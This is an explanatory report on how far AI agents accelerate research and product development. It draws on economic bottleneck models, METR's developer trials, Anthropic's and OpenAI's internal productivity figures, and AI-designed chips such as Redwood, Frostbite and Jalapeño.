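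The share of tasks that people keep will differ greatly between fields. In software, a program is both the design and the product, and computers can run most of the tests. Agents can therefore go through all four stages thousands of times without touching anything physical, as Oettl points out. In drug development, much of the work is experiments on cells, animals and people. Better reasoning can reduce failed experiments, but someone still has to run the rest and wait for the results. If people kept 10% of their tasks in software and 75% in drug development, for example, the table's ceilings would be 225 and 4. These shares are invented, and the measured gains in software are far smaller.

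Even a very large speed-up in one field would not speed up the whole economy to the same degree. Jones calls this a double bottleneck because slow tasks limit progress within each field, and slow fields limit the benefit from fast ones. Software that became 100 times better would not help much with building a house, and people would soon spend only a small part of their income on software.

### How many agents can work on one problem?

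Jones's model assumes that spending twice as much on research always doubles the pace. Other models include diminishing returns but set no limit on the pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses an exponent of ¾, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. A million times as many researchers would then work about 32,000 times as fast. On such assumptions, a decade of rapidly growing AI research effort would bring the equivalent of more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress.

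Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this cannot hold at any scale. Two factories doing the same work make twice as many kettles, but when two research teams do the same work, the second set of results is nearly worthless. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

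His example is a robot factory that wants to produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers would double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, build it in, test it, and then repeat the process using what they have learned. A kettle maker would face the same problem on a smaller scale. A thousand agents could propose a thousand handles in an afternoon, and a large enough laboratory could test them all at once. But if testing a handle with 10,000 lifts takes a week, and each new round of designs depends on how the last handles broke, five rounds still take five weeks.

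Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology to the usual models. This is anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as a simulator that can replace a physical test or software that coordinates a team of agents. In his model, the effective amount of research at any moment is the available effort or the amount that current methods can use, whichever is smaller.

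This matters most if AI comes to do all AI research. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. In the usual models, progress either accelerates without limit or does not, depending on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Trammell assumes that ideas are plentiful enough for an explosion and distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion happens as in the usual models.
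- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case is realistic. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so there is little historical evidence about this one. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents mostly repeat each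 other's work.

His argument applies even if agents are intelligent, and he still expects automated R&D to greatly accelerate innovation in many fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also acknowledges the problem, crediting Trammell with the point that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to divide.

### When faster tools lead to more complex products

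Companies may also use faster tools to develop more complex products, which can take as long to develop as the simpler ones did. This is an example of what economists call a rebound effect, in which a saving leads people to use more of whatever became cheaper. If agents halve the work on each part of a kettle, but the manufacturer responds with a model that has twice as many parts, including a temperature display and a wireless connection, the project still takes 50 weeks.

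MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* notes that today's complex computer chips would be impossible to design without the software that earlier chips made possible. Companies in many fields spent billions on such tools, hoping for better products and lower costs, but the tools did not deliver these automatically. Engineers now have to consider many more factors in much simpler products too. *Simulation-Driven Design*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, mentions coffee pots and conveyor belts that now combine mechanical parts, electronics and software.

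A company that measures only its development time could therefore conclude that its new tools achieved nothing, even though its products had improved. It could also mistake added complexity for improvement, since a more complicated kettle is not always a better one. Extra complexity also creates work for people, who have to decide how the kettle's wireless connection should behave when the water runs out, and then test it. Jones notes that new tools may create new human tasks, which in his model would lower the ceiling on progress.

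In software, the rebound may take the form of more products. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) predicts that cheaper development will make it worthwhile to write programs for individual or temporary needs. It does not determine whether total demand for software will grow by more than production costs fall. For physical products, Göpfert and colleagues worry that faster innovation could shorten the time between product versions, increasing consumption and environmental damage, though it could also produce cleaner technologies.

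### The dispute over size

Published expectations range from barely noticeable growth to a century of progress in a decade. The lowest prominent estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Agrawal and colleagues report that in 2024 he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by at most 0.55% over ten years, and output by at most 0.90%. Both figures are totals for the decade. He considered how AI takes over or assists with existing tasks, and left out any transformation of science because he thought such large advances unlikely within ten years.

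That omission is the weakest part of Acemoglu's estimate. AI has already changed some stages of research, as Agrawal and colleagues note with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The agents that redesigned a stent and laid out a processor did development work too. But a change in how people do research can take a long time to affect the economy, so Acemoglu could be wrong about research and still roughly right about the decade. Agrawal and colleagues cite a model by Charles Jones (not the Jones of the task model) and Christopher Tonetti in which automation eventually accelerates growth, yet output is only 4% above its normal path after 20 years and 19% after 40. Charles Jones had earlier considered growth of 10% a year as a thought experiment.

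Small changes in growth can still matter a great deal. Benjamin Jones considers a rise in annual growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, far less than the tenfold acceleration some people expect. Over 150 years, the higher rate would make people about 50 times as rich as they are today, compared with about 15 times at the lower rate.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects much more. In a 2024 essay that Agrawal and colleagues quote, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is a speed-up of between five times (50 years in 10) and 20 times (100 years in 5). Under Jones's formula, with θ = −1 and a machine share of one third, even infinitely capable AI would have to take over at least a third of present human research tasks for a fivefold speed-up, and about two-thirds for a 20-fold one.

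Amodei's prediction is therefore compatible with strong bottlenecks, but only if AI can do or replace much of the experimental work. He recognises this problem and asks in his essay which other factors become limiting when intelligence is abundant. Jones opens his paper with that passage. Agrawal and colleagues add that the heads of AI companies may be biased, since optimistic predictions help them raise money. This is a reason to check Amodei's argument, but it does not show that he is wrong. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a more general case for a large effect. It accepts that research gets harder as a field advances, but calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or even millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference.

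Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argues that automating ordinary work should be worth more than automating R&D. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that R&D accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of yearly productivity growth in the United States since 1988, roughly a fifth of the 1.9% yearly growth in output per hour of work. About half of the growth came from more capital per worker, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of knowledge. The American economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on R&D labour. The larger economy that results from broad automation could then pay for more machines and more research.

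Epoch AI also doubts that research will be automated early. It reviewed 14 typical tasks of medical scientists and judged that only six need abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and directing studies. Epoch AI argues that by the time AI can do all these tasks, it will also be able to do most other jobs. Product development looks similar, since somebody has to build and test the prototype.

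There are good replies to the first part of this argument. Epoch AI concedes that the statistics might understate R&D's contribution, because other firms benefit from a company's discoveries. If R&D explained all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom's team assumed, a given percentage increase in research would raise output about half as much as the same increase in labour, instead of a fifth as much. Past shares also come from an economy in which researchers were scarce. Jones considers faster R&D arguably the most important economic effect of AI, because it could change the rate of growth itself, whereas producing today's goods more cheaply is a one-time gain.

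The second part, on the difficulty of automating research, is harder to answer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replies that research may not need to be fully automated everywhere. It models several research fields that help each other, in an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors still makes growth explosive within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

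Epoch AI had thought a feedback loop in software alone was unlikely to cause an explosion, because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the value is similar in AI research, the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient, but Epoch AI admits that no good estimate exists. Trammell, who now heads its economics work, considers a technological explosion probable once R&D is automated, but he writes that growth models have so far ignored the limits on parallel work. The six years in the simulation could therefore be too short even if the feedback loops are as strong as Davidson and colleagues assume.

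## How much faster has software development become?

Software is a good place to check these predictions because developers have adopted AI quickly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that 47% of developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates half of the new code at Google. These figures don't measure how much time AI saves, and estimates of its effect range from a slowdown to a fourfold speedup.

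### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Early experiments found large gains, but mostly on artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server. Studies of real work found that developers with AI produced 14% to 51% more, measured in lines of code or proposed changes. Both counts can rise without developers getting more done, because AI may write longer code to do the same thing and people may split one change into several.

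Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured time instead in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Their team at METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced developers from well-known open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

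Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the developers listed their tasks before the coin flips, using AI could not change which tasks the study included. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

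The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warned against applying the result to other settings, because the developers were experts working on large, mature projects with high standards, and only 44% of them had used the trial's main code editor before. Most also used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how fast developers work now, but it is still a good reason to distrust their impressions of AI's effect. These developers misjudged it by almost 40 percentage points, on work they knew extremely well.

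### Why a second trial failed to settle the matter

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (about 1.22 times as fast) and the new ones took 4% less (about 1.04 times as fast). The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

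METR's "speedup of -18%" is a change in completion time, so the minus sign means that the work took less time. Some writers have reported it as a slowdown, partly because METR's wording suggests one.

METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back certain tasks. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to let chance decide whether they could use AI.

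Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the rest, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer leaves four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, AI reduces the total for the remaining six from 60 hours to 52, and the measured saving is only 13%.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer can give an agent a task and work on something else while it runs, so it is unclear how many hours the first task took. Some developers failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

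METR concluded that AI probably sped up these developers and that the true effect was probably larger than the measured one, but it could not say how much larger. The refusals are also evidence of a speedup, since people turned down paid work rather than give up their agents. However, the refusals reflect what developers prefer and expect, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong.

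METR has considered assigning AI use by developer instead of by task, so that each developer would use it for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Shorter trials with higher pay could persuade more of them to take part.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

AI companies report much larger gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company's tools have affected its own staff. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (added to its shared code) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Elsewhere the article gives the baseline for this increase as 2021–2025, which includes the start of the rise in output.

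Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the factor of eight "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research on developers' self-estimates. METR (2026) had thought an earlier staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers. The 130 employees had much better models than the developers in METR's first trial, so a real gain is plausible, but they had no version of the same project done without AI to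 compare with.

Some of the extra work would not have happened without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably not have spent four years on those errors, so the fixes did not save it that much work. Their value is what the company gained from having fewer errors, which may be much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

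### From lines of code to research output

In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much an eightfold increase in code helps research. The note gives Kwa's own view, and some colleagues disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

Suppose that researchers spend a share β of their time on code and the rest on other work, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. A standard economic model combines the two like this:

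research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and changes nothing else, output grows by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa assumes that this share was half, because that was roughly the median of what other people found reasonable. Eight times as much code then multiplies each researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With a share of 30%, the factor would be 1.9, and with 70% it would be 4.3.

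This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Stronger bottlenecks would mean a lower elasticity, so one might expect the gain to shrink considerably. Kwa finds that it hardly changes:

| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
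| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The result changes little with elasticity partly because researchers respond to bottlenecks by changing how they spend their time. At an elasticity of 0.5, faster coding soon makes other work the bottleneck, so they spend more time on that. To write eight times as much code in the little time left, they must have become about 23 times as fast at it, which frees many hours for everything else. At an elasticity of 2, they spend most of the day coding, but a smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold output. The result is also steady partly by coincidence, because the effect of small changes in elasticity cancels out when M is e² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

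At an elasticity of 0.3, researchers would have to code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa considers this implausible and treats 0.5 as the lowest plausible value. This is equivalent to θ = −1, the value Jones took from studies of human teams. Anthropic's figures are therefore compatible with bottlenecks as strong as Jones assumed, but probably not with much stronger ones.

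Strong bottlenecks also cast doubt on the staff's own estimate. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely fast coding would only quadruple a researcher's output (1/0.5² = 4). If bottlenecks are that strong, employees who reported a fourfold gain must either have had AI help with much more than code or have overestimated the gain. Kwa suspects that AI gave some help with other work. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the gain per researcher at an elasticity of 1 would rise from 2.8 times to about 3.2 times.

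Better data on how researchers spend their time would make estimates of the speedup more precise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks researchers' time and experiments as well as lines of code.

AI research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments also need computing power (compute). Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, 2.83 times the labour gives about 1.8 times the progress (2.83^0.55). This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace. By the same formula, doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the output per researcher.

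### Wordy code and code that hardly matters

All these figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which is doubtful. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Kwa's central estimate is that they wrote 1.83 times as many lines with it, but the data are noisy, and the confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing by 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's factor of eight to about 4.4. The gain per researcher would then be about 2.1, and research as a whole would be about 1.5 times as fast.

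Kwa doubts that wordiness can explain much more than this. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it has since risen to eight times. Newer Claude models do not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so most of that later rise must have another cause.

The other cause may be code that hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR now have agents write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws how the tasks in a project depend on each other. If half of Anthropic's new code were like this, and each line of that half were worth a tenth as much as an ordinary line, eight times the code would be worth only 4.4 times as much, even if none of it were wordy. If wordiness and low-value code both applied in full, the factor would fall to 2.4. Each researcher would then produce about 1.55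 times as much, and research as a whole would be about 1.3 times as fast.

That last calculation uses an invented share of nearly useless code, and Kwa thinks a gain below two per researcher is unlikely. A more careful version assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gives a gain of between 2.3 and 2.7. Also allowing for wordiness lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's preferred estimate is about 2.5. The model assumes that people use their time in the best way for research, so it overstates the gain if they are writing more code simply because it has become fun.

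### More code, but how much more software?

Most companies do not sell AI models, and they care about which features reach customers, how often the product fails and how much money it earns. There is much less evidence on these outcomes than on the amount of code written.

The amount of code has grown faster than the number of finished products. Developers made about one billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025 on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. By mid-2026, according to Anthropic, they were making 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI use increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases (versions published for others to use) on GitHub.

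Releases are closer to what customers get, but counting them is also an imperfect measure because a release may contain anything from a typo fix to a year's work. If developers use the time they save to put more into each version, the number of releases won't reflect the extra work.

Some of the missing output is probably waiting for review. Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck in its own work. Much of what agents write is also not good enough to merge. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports with automated tests. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed those tests.

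A lack of good ideas may also hold companies back. One reader replied to Kwa that they could now test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but found good ones about as often as before. That is one person's impression, but it would explain how a company could write far more code without releasing many more useful features.

Epoch AI had three language models estimate how many hours a person would have needed for each of 7,524 proposed changes, and took the median estimate. This should reduce the effect of wordy code, but the models judge each change separately, so they may count the same work twice if it appears in two changes. The method also measures effort rather than value, so a change that would have taken a person a week counts as a week even if no customer wanted it.

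None of these measures covers revenue or how often products fail in use. A kettle maker could release its app twice as often and still lose customers if the app crashed more. The evidence from ordinary software is therefore consistent with a useful gain, but it does not support the claim that finished software has increased tenfold, as the amount of code has.

### OpenAI's models are improving faster

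An AI company's product is its model, so one can also measure how fast its models improve. A language model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and receives a reward when it does well.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over the whole text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one gives a loss of zero. The average loss is also called log-perplexity.

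In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 of its models on part of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

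This does not mean that AI progress, let alone software development, has become seven times as fast. OpenAI's pretraining had made little progress for years, so almost any renewed progress would have looked dramatic. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The models still became much more useful in that time, mostly through improvements after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

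Broader measures of capability do not show the same break in 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article about a later METR note. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional tokens when answering, which a test of single-token prediction would not capture.

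The break could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges testing the models on little text, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the data may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o, long before loss began to fall quickly, so it cannot easily explain the timing. Mowshowitz considers an artefact possible but unlikely. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, showing that the company's loss has been falling too.

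### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

OpenAI's curve shows when loss began to fall faster, but not how much of the change came from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on help from AI. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and then use the computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. The faster fall would then come largely from this backlog, and should slow once OpenAI has worked through it. gw does not insist that this explanation is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

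The most detailed estimate of AI's share concerns a different company and a different measure. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If both figures are right, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

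The doubling is uncertain. Different analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

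The dispute over the 80% is partly about compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments, and that this reduces AI's share to less than half. In the formula that Kwa used, doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is a little under half of the increase.

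Anthropic can afford more experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But total spending does not show how much went to research, and steady growth in compute would support steady progress, not an acceleration. How much of an acceleration to attribute to AI is also partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought more compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI also indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from the extra compute.

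In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger raises a different objection. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason. Nobody credited that speedup to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method.

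METR partly allows for this, since it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. Its 80% figure refers to the acceleration at the time of the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that unreleased models strengthen the case for a real acceleration, because including recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The higher estimate does not show what caused the acceleration, since a better training method would improve unreleased models too.

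If Anthropic's pace did double, METR's and Tadepalli's shares would mean that AI assistance alone made progress between a little under 1.5 and 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's method gives a similar range, from about 1.5 if the code is wordier to 1.8 if it isn't. The agreement is mildly reassuring because Kwa started from lines of code and METR mostly from benchmark scores and internal data, although Kwa and Tadepalli use the same rough formula for compute. If nostalgebraist is right, the true figure is lower. None of these shares applies to OpenAI's pretraining loss, where the backlog may matter much more.

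Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without a shortage of compute for experiments getting in the way, and that this rules out some economists' strongest views about bottlenecks. He adds that compute could still become the limit later, and that part of the progress came from AI research becoming easier rather than from more research. The result does not refute Jones's assumption of θ = −1, because under that assumption machines can speed up progress by as much as 2.25 times without taking over any new tasks.

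## How much faster are chips, machines and drugs developed?

Among physical products, chips are the most like software. Engineers write a chip's design as text and simulate it before anyone manufactures it, so agents can test and revise it much as they would a program. Rocket engines and drugs need much more real-world testing. If bottlenecks work as the economic models suggest, agents should have sped up chip development the most and drug development the least.

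The evidence broadly fits that expectation, but it is weaker than the evidence for software. It consists mostly of companies' accounts of single projects, and none of these companies repeated the project without AI for comparison.

### From specification to silicon

A chip's specification states what the chip must compute, how fast, and with how much power. Architects divide the chip into large blocks, such as arithmetic units and memories. Engineers then describe each block in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which defines how stored values change with each tick of the chip's clock. Other engineers verify the code by simulating it with test inputs and by using formal tools to prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur.

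Next, software translates the RTL code into standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, and works out where to place them and how to wire them. This produces a layout, a file with the exact shapes the factory must print in each layer of the chip. Sending the layout to the factory is called tape-out. The factory takes months to make the first chips, and engineers then test them before mass production.

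Mistakes become much more expensive after tape-out, because correcting them can require another manufacturing run rather than just editing text and simulating again. Siemens and the Wilson Research Group found in 2024 that only 14% of the chip projects they surveyed avoided an extra run, the lowest share in about 20 years of their surveys. For many companies, a tool that prevented one extra run could therefore save more time than one that wrote the RTL code instantly.

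### Redwood, a chip designed in two weeks

In August 2026, Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots, drones and similar devices. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system then designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. It wrote the RTL code, the test environments, the drivers and the low-level programs that carry out an AI model's calculations. According to *Redwood* (2026), the company's paper, nobody intervened below the level of the specification.

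A small version of Redwood currently runs at 250 megahertz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. It answers queries using openly available language models such as Qwen. This is good evidence that the logic works, since serious errors would probably cause crashes or nonsensical answers. Architect Labs reports that the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA contained no bugs.

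Engineers can learn much less from an FPGA about a finished chip's speed and power use, because the finished chip would have different physical circuits. Architect Labs compared Redwood with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and reported 1.75 times the throughput at 1.9 times lower power. The comparison uses measured figures for the Jetson but projects Redwood's from the FPGA to a Samsung manufacturing process. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Peddie still calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

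The company describes Redwood as "fully verified". The tests for every block reached more than 95% coverage, meaning they exercised more than 95% of the code and of a list of situations to test, but no test covers a situation missing from the list. The AI system also wrote both the design and the test environments, so if it misread a sentence in the specification, the tests could contain the same misreading and the design would still pass. Running real AI models on the FPGA is a partial safeguard against this, because those models come from elsewhere.

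The AI system is no longer the slowest part of this work. When the architects change the specification, the system can regenerate, verify and redeploy the hardware in under 48 hours. The exception is work on the whole chip, where speed is limited by how long conventional design software takes to run. The next stage is manufacturing, which Redwood has not yet reached.

Suppose a company takes nine months to design and verify a chip, and another nine to manufacture, test and install it. Cutting design and verification to two weeks makes that stage almost 20 times as fast, but the whole project only shrinks from 18 months to nine and a half, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the first chips have a flaw that adds six months, most of the time saved is lost.

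### Frostbite, a processor that exists only in simulation

People chose Redwood's architecture, but Architect Labs gave that job to its agents for its next project. *Introducing Frostbite* (November 2026) describes a general-purpose processor for which agents developed the instruction set, the circuits, the final layout and the compiler, which translates programs into a form the chip can run. People chose the 25 test programs that defined what the chip should be good at.

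In an ordinary program, almost any instruction may change a value that a later one needs. A fast processor therefore uses a lot of circuitry to work out which instructions it can safely run at the same time. Frostbite avoids this problem with interaction nets, an idea from 1990, which represent a program as a network of nodes. The chip computes by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. Pairs that are ready for rewriting never overlap, so the chip can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same result.

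Architect Labs illustrates the advantage with a small puzzle, placing five queens on a five-by-five chessboard. The search takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of rewrites that must be done one after another is 262 steps. The chip could therefore do about 12 rewrites at once on average.

The agents began by reading research papers and building simple models in Python, and then wrote a 141-page proposal, which the team later deleted. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that the first circuit design showed many of the proposal's numbers were physically impossible. From then on, groups of agents proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the chip. They also came up with a feature nobody had asked for, in which idle parts of the chip take work from busy neighbouring parts and switch off when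 there is none to take.

The agents could use ten of the test programs to tune the design. The company kept the other 15 for the final evaluation.

| Test programs | Performance per watt, relative to a conventional core |
|---|---|
| 10 used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| 15 held back | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The overall figure is a geometric mean, (6.02^10 × 3.83^15)^(1/25) = 4.59. The 3.83 for the held-back programs is a better guide to how Frostbite would handle a new program, because the agents had no chance to fit the design to them. Fitting may not explain the whole gap between 6.02 and 3.83, since the held-back programs might offer less work that the chip can do in parallel.

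Even the 3.83 depends on simulated power figures, because nobody has manufactured Frostbite. The rival core is also modest, similar to the small cores that phones use for background tasks. Architect Labs does not name it, for legal reasons, which makes the comparison hard for others to repeat. Some test programs were 64 times smaller than the standard versions. Small programs are more likely to fit into the chip's local memories, so they can avoid moving data in and out of larger memories, which uses a lot of power.

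Customers could not run software written for today's processors on Frostbite, and programmers would have to write new programs in a language called Vine. In contrast, the processor that Verkor's agent laid out in 12 hours used an existing instruction set, so it had software from the start. Agents may also help rewrite programs for Frostbite, but that would take time beyond the design work.

### AI-designed circuits in manufactured chips

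OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is further along because physical chips have been made. OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom contributed expertise in areas such as connectivity. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models.

It is hard to say how many of those months AI saved. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, takes the schedule as confirmation that AI speeds up chip design, but also credits OpenAI's spending, pragmatic design decisions and strong team. Tom's Hardware found it unclear how much the companies had used AI.

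OpenAI gave more detail in a November report, which 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news article, summarises. Engineers had used the company's models on the Jalapeño chip since early 2025, starting with GPT-4o, which was not built for chip design. A change that a model suggested to one multiplier cut its standard-cell area by about 15% and its delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI estimates that such changes reduced cell area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed that the changes work.

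These results are more solid than Redwood's projections, but they measure how much the chip improved, not whether it was ready sooner. The closest thing to a measured speed-up comes from OpenAI's work with AMD, where models rewrote the RTL code for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily, but the models still improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI equates this to about a year of ordinary progress in less than five months.

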